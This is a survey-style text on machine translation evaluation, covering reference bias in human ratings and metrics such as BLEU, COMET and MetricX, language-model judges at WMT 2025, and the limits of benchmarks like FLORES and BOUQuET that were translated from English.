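Researchers rely on BLEU less than they used to, but they still use it. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes BLEU as the main metric in nearly all translation papers "until recently". The thesis still uses it, arguing that it identifies poor translations and detects large improvements. Both uses are compatible with the evidence on reference bias, which distorts comparisons most when strong systems differ mainly in style.

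*Pearmut* (2026), which presents a tool for human evaluation, suggests that much translation research still depends on automatic scores. It surveys 108 translation papers from three major conferences in 2025. Of the 81 that called for human evaluation, 55 had none. The survey did not record which metrics those papers used, so some may have relied on trained metrics, which have their own biases.

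## Reference bias in human raters, trained metrics and language-model judges

BLEU penalises correct paraphrases because it only counts words shared with the reference. Human raters and trained metrics tolerate rewording better than BLEU because they can recognise that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. However, many trained metrics still rely more on the reference than on the source text. Scoring without a reference avoids that problem but introduces other errors.

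### People who rate against a reference

WMT's crowd workers used to rate outputs against the reference alone. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference changes such ratings. They took 100 Chinese news sentences, each with one machine translation into English and four human translations by different professional teams. Four groups of five native English speakers each used a different human translation as the reference, and rated from 1 to 5 how much of its meaning the output expressed. Five other raters compared the same outputs with the Chinese.

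The output "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 in the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself". Over all 100 sentences, the four groups' averages were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Raters with the same reference agreed slightly more often than raters with different references (kappa 0.197 against 0.163). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biased the raters.

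Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) re-analysed the data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and disputed this. The original confidence intervals came from 50 resamples of 20 pairs of raters, drawn without replacement, and covered too small a share of the resulting distribution. With a standard procedure, the intervals for the two kinds of pair overlapped, so the difference in kappa could be due to chance.

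Ma and colleagues also argued that the groups' averages could differ because some raters are stricter than others. The averages spanned 0.76 points, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient of the five raters given the same reference ranged from 0.55 to 0.97. But averages of five raters vary less than individual raters do. By a rough calculation, rater differences of that size would spread the four group averages over only about 0.3 points. The reference therefore probably did shift the ratings, even though the kappa result fails.

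A shift in the average rating does not show that raters reward similar wording. The group with the highest average rating had the reference that gave the lowest BLEU score (0.106, compared with up to 0.168 for the others), whereas a preference for shared words would produce the opposite pattern. A reference can also lower every rating because it contains a detail or a mistake that the outputs lack. Since WMT compared all systems with the same reference, such a shift would not change their ranking.

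Ma and colleagues ran a second experiment to test directly whether raters prefer outputs worded like the reference. They used the same 100 translations and 70 from English into Spanish. Professional translators corrected each output using the source text, without a reference. Crowd workers then rated every output from 0 to 100, once against an ordinary reference and once against its own corrected version. The corrected version differs from the output only where the translator found something wrong, so similarity to someone else's wording cannot affect that score. Each average included at least 15 ratings.

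| Scores compared with ratings against the corrected version | Chinese to English | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings against an ordinary reference | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| BLEU for single sentences | 0.399 | 0.588 |

The figures are correlations. If raters had rewarded likeness to the reference, many outputs would have scored high against the reference and low against the correction, or the reverse. Only two clear cases of this appeared. One came from a mistake in the reference. In the other, the system translated "A straightforward man" as *Un hombre sencillo* ("a simple man"), while the reference had *Un hombre sincero* ("a sincere man"). Both translations are acceptable.

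The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fomicheva and Specia asked whether the reference affects how high the ratings are, while the other study used a correlation, which ignores any shift that affects all outputs equally. Fomicheva and Specia also chose the sentences whose four references gave the most different automatic scores, so the effect should be smaller on ordinary sentences.

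The second experiment is the better test of reference bias, but the translations it used were poor, with average ratings of 2 to 2.7 out of 5 in the Chinese data. When translations differ in obvious errors, a small preference for familiar wording hardly affects the correlation. The preference would matter more in comparing today's best systems, whose translations are mostly correct and differ in style.

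### Raters who work from the source text

Ma and colleagues gave practical reasons for showing raters only the reference. Raters then need to know only the target language, and comparing texts in one language is quicker and easier than comparing across two. Crowd workers shown both the source and the reference would probably ignore the source, and bilingual raters differ in how well they know the source language.

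WMT's organisers have since moved to raters who compare the output with the source text. The ESA and MQM annotators of 2025 marked errors this way, so the organisers could rank the human reference alongside the systems, which is impossible when raters use the reference as their standard. In the small bilingual group of 2016, raters who worked from the source were about as consistent (kappa 0.190) as raters who shared a reference (0.197).

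Rating against the source requires more skilled raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues found that crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with professional translators' MQM annotations, and that some automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowd workers did. The low ratings for WMT's paraphrased reference in 2020 suggest that raters who see the source still have some preferences about wording.

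### Trained metrics with machine-translated references

A trained metric learns from past human ratings, so it could learn that a good translation need not resemble the reference. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues tested this in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) by replacing WMT's 2021 human references with machine translations at test time. MQM annotators had marked no errors in these translations, which always came from a system other than the ones under comparison.

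These substitutes were accurate but more literal. For "even in fresh air", the human reference had *auch im Freien* ("also outdoors"), while the machine reference had *auch an der frischen Luft*, which copies the English phrase. This risk is realistic because researchers have found traces of machine translation in some of WMT's own references.

To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared two versions of one metric, Prism. The original version uses a multilingual translation model and has no human ratings in its training data. It measures how easily the model can turn the reference into the output, and the reverse:

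Prism(o, r) = ½ S(o | r) + ½ S(r | o)

Here o is the output, r is the reference, and S(y | x) is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of y given x. For the second version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on pairs of translations that an annotator had scored differently, using 2020 data. The main training penalty was

L = max{0, ε − S(o⁺ | r) + S(o⁻ | r)}

where o⁺ is the better translation, o⁻ is the worse one, and ε is 0.1. The penalty is zero once the better translation scores at least 0.1 higher. A matching term did the same for the reverse direction.

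The table gives averages over English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. The segment columns show Kendall's τ with human judgments, multiplied by 100, and the system columns show the percentage of system pairs that the metric ranked in the same order as the annotators did.

| Metric | Segments, human reference | Segments, machine reference | Systems, human reference | Systems, machine reference |
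|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 11.9 | 11.2 | 73.8 | 64.7 |
| chrF | 15.7 | 12.6 | 74.1 | 61.4 |
| Prism, original | 21.8 | 20.8 | 77.0 | 64.0 |
| Prism, fine-tuned | 25.1 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| COMET | 28.3 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |

Machine references lowered every average, but fine-tuning roughly halved Prism's segment-level drop. This is probably because the annotators who supplied the training data judged translations against the source text, so they gave credit to good translations that differed from the reference.

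The protection is only partial. When scoring whole systems, the fine-tuned Prism still lost about nine points of pairwise accuracy, and for English to Russian it fell from 80.2% to 61.5%. COMET lost almost nothing on average, but its accuracy started below BLEU's, and for English to German it rose. Pairwise accuracy is calculated from a small number of systems and is noisy, so the segment results are more reliable.

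### Which input moves a trained metric

COMET, XCOMET and some versions of MetricX take the source text, the output and a reference as input. In principle, such a metric could check the output against the source and use the reference only as a guide. For example, in the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, an output that makes it Ravi's contradicts the reference but is still a fair translation, because the source allows both readings. This can be seen only by checking the source.

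*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, which gives this example, also measures whether the source or the reference matters more to a metric's score. The researchers scored 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions with the correct source and reference, then with an unrelated sentence as the source, and then with an unrelated sentence as the reference. When only the reference is wrong, the translation still matches the source, so the score from a metric that checks meaning against the source should change little.

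| Metric | Original score | Source swapped | Reference swapped | Effect of reference ÷ effect of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

COMET's scores barely changed when the source was unrelated to the translation. Swapping the reference had a larger effect than swapping the source in 99.5% of examples for COMET, 96.2% for XCOMET and 74.9% for MetricX. XCOMET is also trained to mark translation errors, which may be why it uses the source more than COMET does.

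For translation into English, swapping the reference worsened the MetricX score by 13.6 points and swapping the source worsened it by 8.1. For translation out of English, the figures were almost equal, at 10.7 and 10.8. The source mattered more for German, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, and the reference mattered more for French and Russian.

*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* suggests that MetricX may rely more on whichever input is in English, since its training data included several directions with English sources. That would fit most of the results, but English was the source or the target in every test, so tests between two other languages would be needed to separate the effect of familiarity with English from the effect of each input's role.

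An unrelated reference is an extreme case. Real references are usually correct but worded in one particular way, and the small segment-level losses that Vamvas and colleagues measured show that trained metrics can cope with a change of wording. The swapping test is more relevant to references that contain errors. COMET will tend to follow a mistaken reference, particularly if an output repeats the mistake.

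### Scores with and without references at WMT 2025

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported on WMT's 2025 metrics contest in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, whose subtitle includes "References Still Help". They compared 48 metrics and language-model judges with human ESA and MQM scores, and measured agreement in two ways. The system score reflects how closely a metric matches the annotators on which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is. The segment score reflects how closely its ranking of different translations of the same segment matches theirs. Both scores are 1 when agreement is complete. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

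| Metric | Uses a reference | System score | Segment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (prompted OpenAI o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER (prompted OpenAI o3) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 (compares word meanings) | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
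| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand (output only) | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The paired rows are the best evidence on the value of a reference, because each pair uses much the same method with and without one. Adding a reference improved TASER and MetricX-25 on both measures, by 0.013 to 0.050. GPT-4.1 got the best system score without a reference, but it was much weaker on single segments, where simple metrics such as YiSi-1 and chrF scored highest.

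That last result surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had won in recent years. They suggested it might be due to their choice of difficult source texts, segments of about 100 words, and more languages than before. They also replaced one of their two measures with an older one to see whether it was responsible, but the results barely changed. A trained metric does worse on kinds of text and languages missing from its training data, a problem chrF avoids because it isn't trained.

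Sentinel-cand is a control that receives only the output, so it can detect clumsy text but not a mistranslation. It still agreed with human raters slightly better than COMETKiwi-22, a reference-free metric that also receives the source text. On this test, COMETKiwi-22 got little benefit from the source.

### When the reference is poor

Lavie and colleagues then checked whether reference quality mattered. They compared five language pairs in which annotators had ranked the human reference alone in first place with three in which it ranked low (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German). For each metric, they computed how much the average system score changed between the two groups.

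| Metric | Uses a reference | Change from good to poor references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | −0.030 |
| Mistral-7B as judge | No | +0.164 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | No | +0.199 |

Metrics that compare the output only with the reference lost the most. COMET-22 lost much less, even though an unrelated reference strongly affected an older COMET model. This fits the 2023 finding that replacing a weak Chinese-to-English reference improved every reference-based metric.

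However, the small language models gained up to 0.2 without ever receiving a reference, so the two groups must differ in something besides reference quality. The models probably know Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, which were in the other group. With only eight language pairs, the size of reference quality's effect is uncertain, though the word-matching metrics' losses are large and all in the expected direction.

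### What reference-free judges bring in

Without a reference, no single translator's wording affects the score, and organisers can test languages for which they have no human translation. But the judge then has to rely on its own knowledge, which varies by language.

Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, ran nine reference-free metrics on FLORES-200, a set of professional translations, in 41,412 directions. They reasoned that a reliable metric should score professional work close to the maximum of 1. MetricX had the highest average score across all directions, at only 0.62, and COMETKiwi averaged 0.33. ReMedy, a metric built from a reward model, gave the highest score in 39.5% of directions, and a small Qwen language model did so in 29.0%.

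Scores were higher when a metric's documentation listed the target language as supported, which suggests that a low score often reflects the metric's poor coverage of the language. The study had no human ratings, though, so a metric that tends to give high scores would also have done well. The study is better evidence that scores are not comparable across translation directions than evidence of which metric to use.

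Reference-free judges can also miss complete failures. Some systems at WMT 2025 wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the required Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric identified translations that annotators scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 as a percentage, using the best cut-off for each metric.

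| Judge | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| GEMBA-v2 (prompted GPT-4.1 mini) | 76 | 25 | 29 |
| Control given only the source text | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The control in the last row never receives the translation, so its 76 for Arabic is probably what a metric would get by flagging everything. By that standard, Claude 4 and GEMBA-v2 hardly detected the wrong variety of Arabic, while the human annotator noticed it almost every time.

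Language-model judges are also poor at finding the minor errors that separate good systems. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gave four language models the same instructions as human MQM annotators and compared the errors they marked in WMT's 2023 data. For major errors, the F1 overlap was 0.45 between two human annotators and 0.31 to 0.43 between models and humans. For minor errors, it was 0.33 between humans and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and humans.

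On passages that people had marked as awkward, the models scored between 0.01 and 0.13. A judge that misses awkward wording scores literal translations too highly, which can reintroduce a preference for literal output even without a reference. People also agreed poorly with each other, both on awkwardness (0.19) and on overall scores, so some of the judges' apparent error is noise in the human ratings.

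It is harder to establish whether a judge favours output in its own style. In WMT 2025's preliminary ranking, GPT-4.1 and Command A were both judges and entrants, which allows a small check. For English to Czech, the Command A judge gave GPT-4.1's translations 84.2, its highest score, and its own model's translations 78.2. The GPT-4.1 judge ranked its own model second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Egyptian Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge again ranked its own model second, while the Command A judge ranked GPT-4.1 fourth. These scores show no consistent favouritism towards a judge's own model.

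That comparison would not reveal a preference shared by all large language models. In Egyptian Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge gave its four highest scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Command A, all general-purpose models. CometKiwi, the reference-free trained metric in the same ranking, scored all four well below the specialised translation systems. The judge's high scores may reflect better translations or a familiar style, and automatic scores cannot show which.

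Some evidence also favours language-model judges. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had native speakers of five languages rate translations made with instructions about audience and tone. A Gemini 3 Flash judge's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.73 to 0.87, compared with 0.27 to 0.62 for XCOMET. Giving the judge a reference changed its agreement with the speakers by less than 0.07, in no consistent direction.

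Part of the reason is that the best translation depended on the purpose. For a sarcastic message between friends, the English "I am glad that you agree" became *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement* ("Oh great, you agree after all"). Merx and colleagues report that traditional metrics often penalised such adapted translations. The judge received the instructions but XCOMET did not, so the comparison shows the value of that information as well as of a language model.

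### Metrics used for both tuning and testing

Developers now use metrics to build systems as well as to test them. They can choose among candidate translations with a metric or use its score as a reward in training. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* combined five scores to limit the influence of any one metric: two from language-model judges, two from trained metrics that use references, and one from CometKiwi. Some participants had trained directly on the judges' prompt, GEMBA-ESA, so combining scores could not fully protect the ranking.

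One likely case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, which did far better in that ranking than with human annotators. It came 21st of 35 for English to Bhojpuri, where the organisers trusted none of the trained metrics and used only chrF++ against a human reference. The system may simply be weak in Bhojpuri, but the result is consistent with its lead having depended on trained metrics and judges.

In English-to-Czech, CometKiwi scored the Laniqo system slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.643 to 0.633), but the GPT-4.1 judge scored it far below (69.9 to 91.5). Selecting Laniqo's outputs with a metric similar to CometKiwi would produce this pattern.

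Lavie and colleagues estimated the effect across the contest by removing systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. Most of the remaining systems were general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table gives each metric's system score before and after the removal.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
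| MetricX-25 without a reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Sentinel-cand (output only) | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

The trained metrics improved, while BLEU and the strongest judge barely changed. Few developers now tune on BLEU, which makes it more useful as a test. Sentinel-cand, which never receives the source text, improved more than almost any other metric. Tuned systems may therefore have learned to write text that scores well on this family of metrics, whether or not it matches the source. Removing systems also changes the mix of quality in the test, so tuning may not explain the whole gain. Lavie and colleagues advise against testing a system with any metric used to train it.

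### When a reference helps and when it misleads

A reference adds information and adds bias. The information is a correct rendering of the source in the target language, which a metric can compare with the output more easily than it can compare two languages. The bias is extra credit for outputs that happen to resemble that rendering. For two systems, the difference in a metric's scores can be written as

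D = d + b + e

where d is the true difference in quality, b is the difference in credit for likeness to the reference, and e is the metric's random error. A reference makes e smaller and b larger. A longer test also makes e smaller but leaves b unchanged, so it cannot repair a ranking that b has reversed.

References should therefore be most useful for scoring single segments and for comparing systems of very different quality, and most misleading when two strong systems differ mainly in style. The 2025 results only partly fit this. The reference helped TASER more at the segment level than at the system level, but it helped MetricX-25 more at the system level.

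The quality of the reference matters as much as how researchers use it. For English to Chinese, annotators ranked the 2025 reference well below the best systems, so a metric that rewards similarity to it rewards translations that people consider mediocre. A source-based judge is the better choice for this pair if it handles both languages well and nobody tuned the systems on it. For Icelandic, annotators ranked the reference first, so similarity to it is a reasonable sign of quality.

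Reference-free judges are least reliable for languages with little training data, so the organisers fell back on chrF++ and a human reference for Bhojpuri and Maasai, even though chrF++ correlates poorly with human judgment elsewhere. Dropping references, as WMT planned to do for many language pairs in 2026, is therefore riskier for languages like these than for major ones.

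## Benchmarks translated from English into many languages

Some systems now translate among hundreds of languages, far more than WMT's yearly contest covers. To test them, researchers have mostly paid translators to put one set of English sentences into every other language. In such a benchmark, the source text is natural only when a system translates out of English.

### How FLORES was made

The most widely used benchmark of this kind is Meta's FLORES. For *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) took 3,001 sentences from 842 English articles. About a third of the sentences came from each of Wikinews, Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Professional translators then translated them into 100 other languages.

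The researchers gave two reasons for starting from English. Many languages have few Wikipedia articles with well-formed sentences, and a separate test for each of several thousand language pairs would need translators who could read both languages of each pair.

For each language, one agency translated the sentences and a second marked the errors, which produced a quality score from 0 to 100. Translations that scored below 90 went back to the translators. Forty-five languages needed retranslation, and some were left out because they never reached 90. Software also compared each translation with the output of online translation engines, because a reference copied from an engine would give that engine an unfair advantage. These checks catch copying and mistakes, but not translationese.

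*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a Meta project to build translation systems for 200 languages, extended the FLORES-101 benchmark to FLORES-200, which uses the same English sentences. The current version is called FLORES+.

### Three directions through the same sentences

Because every version has the same content, researchers can use any language as the source and any other as the target. The table shows three of these directions.

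| Direction | Source text | Reference | Natural side |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Swahili | Original English | Swahili translated from English | Source (source-original) |
| Swahili to English | Swahili translated from English | Original English | Target (target-original) |
| Swahili to Hindi | Swahili translated from English | Hindi translated from English | Neither |

In the last two rows, a correct translation can lose credit. Suppose the English article contains the sentence "She won the race", and the Swahili version is *Alishinda mbio*, which can mean that either a man or a woman won. A system translating from Swahili to English may write "He won the race", which is correct for the Swahili but differs from the English original used to score it.

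The Hindi version is *Vah dauṛ jīt gaī*, in which the verb form shows that the winner is a woman. The Hindi translator knew this from the English sentence. A system translating from Swahili to Hindi gets only the Swahili sentence, which doesn't give the winner's gender, so it has to guess the verb form used in the reference.

The shared English origin can also raise a system's score. If the Swahili and Hindi translators both kept the order of the English clauses, a system that follows the Swahili closely will match the Hindi reference more often than if a translator had written that reference directly from the Swahili.

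In most translation directions of such a benchmark, both the source and the reference are translations. A benchmark with n languages has n(n − 1) directions, of which n − 1 are from English and n − 1 are into English, so each of these groups makes up 1/n of the total. FLORES-101 has 100 source-original directions, 100 target-original ones and 9,900 in which both sides are translations.

### Evidence on the direction of the test

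Goyal and colleagues acknowledged that every source text except the English one is a translation. They conjectured that this matters little for low-resource languages (those with little training data), because systems still make severe mistakes in them. They did not test the conjecture, and a study they cite gives a reason to doubt it. Zhang and Toral found that translated source text tended to raise WMT's human scores most where systems were weakest. Scores for low-resource languages might therefore be the most inflated, though rankings of systems may still be mostly right.

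Federmann, Kocmi and Xin (2022) looked at translation direction in *NTREX-128*, another benchmark translated from English. Professional translators translated the 1,997 English sentences of WMT's 2019 news test into 128 languages or language variants. Bilingual annotators then rated how well each translated segment conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100, and the researchers sent back any segment that scored below 50 for correction.

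The NTREX-128 paper uses a reference-free version of COMET to compare scores for translation out of English, the original direction, with scores for translation into English. For "a sizable subset of languages", scores were higher into English, where the input was itself a translation. The paper therefore recommends using NTREX-128 only to test translation out of English.

This is weaker evidence than the WMT studies because it depends on one automatic metric, with no human ratings of the two directions. COMET may simply score English output higher. Federmann and colleagues also found that its score ranges were not comparable across language pairs, and that for some languages the scores "appear broken", perhaps because COMET had seen no training examples in them. The paper leaves the per-language results to an online repository, so it does not report the size of the difference.

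Published FLORES scores do not isolate the effect either. A multilingual model that Goyal and colleagues tested averaged about 20 BLEU into English and 16 out of English. The score into English might be higher because the source text is translated, or because the model was trained on far more English than most other languages. BLEU scores in different target languages are also not directly comparable.

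### Faults with other causes

Some faults of FLORES are unrelated to the direction of translation. A sentence about an English tennis tournament may be hard to translate into a language without tennis vocabulary, even when the source text is natural English. Mistranslations are a separate fault and can occur in a benchmark translated from any language.

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker each of Asante Twi, Japanese, South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, to check the first 50 FLORES+ sentences. Because the original quality formula had not been published in detail, the researchers made their own:

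Score = (3C + 2m + M) / 3n

Here C is the number of correct sentences, m and M are the numbers of sentences with minor and major errors, and n is the total number of sentences. A sentence with a critical error gets no credit. The second score in the table subtracts error penalties per word, as in MQM.

| Language | Correct sentences, of 50 | Critical errors | First score | Score per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
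| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70.0 | 94.1 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64.0 | 85.8 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40.0 | 70.9 |

Taguchi and colleagues concluded that the translations often fall short of the 90% standard. The comparison is inexact because they used two scoring formulas that both differ from the original. Under the first, 50 sentences with one minor error each would score only 67, and Asante Twi scores above 90 under the second. Many of the South Azerbaijani errors concerned spelling conventions, such as a missing invisible character between letters. Each language had only one annotator, so it is unclear how far another speaker would agree. Still, only one Jinghpaw sentence in 50 was correct, which is a poor result under any formula.

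In one English sentence, police had asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because of traffic. The Jinghpaw version was an instruction to move aside and organise "the houses that blocked the way". This error spoils the reference for systems translating into Jinghpaw. It also spoils the source text for systems translating out of Jinghpaw, so even a perfect translation of it will not match the English original.

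Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied question sets for language models that had been machine-translated from English into 20 European languages. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on questions with translation errors, after controlling for whether the model could answer the English question, but the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. This result may not carry over to translation tests, where a system can also score higher by resembling a faulty reference.

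The annotators of FLORES+ also reported topics that were hard to translate. Speakers of Asante Twi and Jinghpaw did not know how to express a sports "season". Jinghpaw has no native word for spring because the region where people speak it does not have four seasons. Even the Japanese annotator did not know the term "co-driver" from motor racing.

Taguchi and colleagues also worried that names make the test too easy. They built dummy translations containing only filler words and the names copied from each English sentence, and these averaged 0.29 BLEU. If this score is on the same 0-to-100 scale as the paper's other BLEU scores, it is close to zero and does not show that copying names makes much difference.

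Their experiment with Jinghpaw translation is more informative. They fine-tuned a translation model from the No Language Left Behind project on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and filtered web data. The table shows BLEU scores for translation from Jinghpaw to English.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 14.0 | 4.9 |
| Jinghpaw narratives | 2.3 | 13.4 |
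| Dialogues | 16.7 | 22.4 |

A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected a model that improved on both other sets. Part of the gain on the narratives comes from about 38,000 training sentences taken from the same collection. The model also improved on the dialogues, which did not come from that collection.

The narratives include folktales told in Jinghpaw, so for translation into English their source text is natural, while the FLORES+ source text is a translation. The two sets also differ in topic and in the quality of their Jinghpaw. Any of these differences could explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, and the experiment cannot separate them.

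### BOUQuET and WMT24++

*BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to avoid starting from English. Linguists wrote new sentences in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. There are 250 sentences in each language, arranged in paragraphs and covering eight kinds of text, such as dialogue, fiction, social media posts and instructions. The linguists also translated their sentences into English and added notes on context for later translators.

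One purpose was to let people translate from a language other than English, because it is easier to find someone who speaks Guarani and Spanish than Guarani and English. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Omnilingual MT* that a FLORES sentence may mention a person only by name or title, so a translator whose language marks gender has to guess the person's gender. The notes address this weakness.

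Meta's *BOUQuET* has since added Egyptian Arabic as an eighth original language. Its dataset page lists 275 language varieties and 1,062 suggested translation directions, 514 of them without English. The dataset has 854 public test sentences and a column with each sentence's original text.

Writing BOUQuET in eight languages makes its topics and styles more varied, but most of its source text is still translated. Every English or Swahili sentence is a translation, because neither is one of the original languages. For translation from Spanish to Hindi, if the eight languages contribute equally, one sentence in eight was originally written in Spanish, one in Hindi, and the other six are translations in both languages. WMT's test sets had a similar mixture before 2014.

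A researcher can use the original-text column to keep only the sentences first written in Spanish. That would leave about 107 of the public test sentences, far fewer than the roughly 385 that Graham and colleagues wanted for retesting Microsoft's system. Subsets like this are too small to distinguish between systems of similar quality.

Sentences may also go through several translations. A sentence written in Hindi could pass through English and Spanish before a volunteer translates it into Quechua. Each step can simplify the text or lose a detail, much as in Edunov and colleagues' experiment with text translated twice.

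In the first tests, Andrews and colleagues had three systems translate from English into the seven original languages. Each system's average CometKiwi score was higher than on an older benchmark, NLLB-MD, which suggested that BOUQuET was easier. They welcomed this because simpler sentences are easier for volunteers to translate. But the scores may be higher partly because the English source was itself a translation. Meta's Llama came last on CometKiwi but first on another metric, MetricX.

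Later results help explain why scores into English are higher. Alastruey and colleagues tested two models on translation between English and five African languages (Bambara, Ganda, Mossi, Wolof and Yoruba). The table gives the average scores before fine-tuning on chrF++, a metric that counts the characters and words a translation shares with the reference translation.

| Model | Benchmark | Out of English | Into English | Gap |
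|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | FLORES+ | 29.0 | 39.8 | 10.7 |
| NLLB | BOUQuET | 31.8 | 39.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | FLORES+ | 10.1 | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | BOUQuET | 8.5 | 14.5 | 6.0 |

Scores were also higher into English than out of it on BOUQuET, where the English is never natural. Most of the gap on FLORES+ therefore probably comes from something other than its natural English reference, such as the models' better command of English. The gap is somewhat larger on FLORES+, as expected if test direction has a small effect. But after NLLB was fine-tuned on one new training set, the gap was larger on BOUQuET (12.8 against 11.1), so the difference between the benchmarks is not a reliable measure of translationese.

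WMT24++, which Daniel Deutsch and colleagues published in 2025, extends WMT's 2024 test set to 55 languages and dialects by adding translations of the English text, so it is source-original only for translation out of English. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter* (2025) added six varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland.

Much of this growth comes through the Open Language Data Initiative, which runs a WMT shared task for contributors of open datasets. Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data* that seven of the eight accepted submissions extended or revised existing datasets. The 2026 programme, listed on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, includes versions of FLORES+ in Chakma and Savoyard, a Ladin version of BOUQuET, and Chechen additions to BOUQuET and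 WMT24++. A new language in FLORES+ can be paired with all the others, but only the direction from English into that language is source-original.

### One source text or many

Using the same English source for every language holds the content fixed, so if a system scores worse from English into Swahili than into Hindi, the difference is not due to harder source texts. The metric can still distort the comparison, because languages differ in how they build and separate words. Goyal and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a version of BLEU that splits text in every language with the same tool. The correlation between its scores and those from a specialised tool was 0.99 for Hindi but only 0.41 for Tamil.

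Scores for different source languages are most comparable when the target is English, because the system has to produce the same English sentences and the metric uses the same references. But the Swahili and Hindi inputs, for example, are both translations, so the scores also depend on how each translator worked. If the Swahili translator followed the English closely and the Hindi translator rephrased it freely, Swahili may look easier to translate.

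If the Swahili test used texts originally written in Swahili, as WMT's current main test does with its source languages, it would better estimate how well a system handles a Nairobi newspaper. But the Hindi test would then contain different texts, and a five-point gap between the two languages could come from that difference alone.

Using native text for every translation direction is also expensive. Translating 3,001 English sentences into 100 languages takes about 300,000 sentence translations. Translating 3,001 native sentences from each of 101 languages into the other 100 would take about 30 million. Goyal and colleagues argued that being able to test neglected pairs such as Xhosa–Zulu or Spanish–Aymara was worth the risk of evaluating on translated text. This is reasonable for testing whether a system can translate between two languages at all, but even a few hundred sentences by Swahili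 writers would be a more realistic test of whether a system is good enough for Swahili news.

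## Evaluation designs that remove or reduce the confounds

Since 2019, WMT's organisers have changed the source text, the rating protocol and the references in their main test. Other researchers have built tests that score a translation without comparing it to a reference. Most of these designs remove one confound but leave others, and some add a new one.

### Source-original test sets

WMT stopped using translated source text in 2019, after the teams that retested Microsoft's system recommended the change. Kocmi and colleagues report that in 2025 every source text was "originally written in the source language and subsequently translated into the target languages", because translationese in the source text can make an evaluation less accurate.

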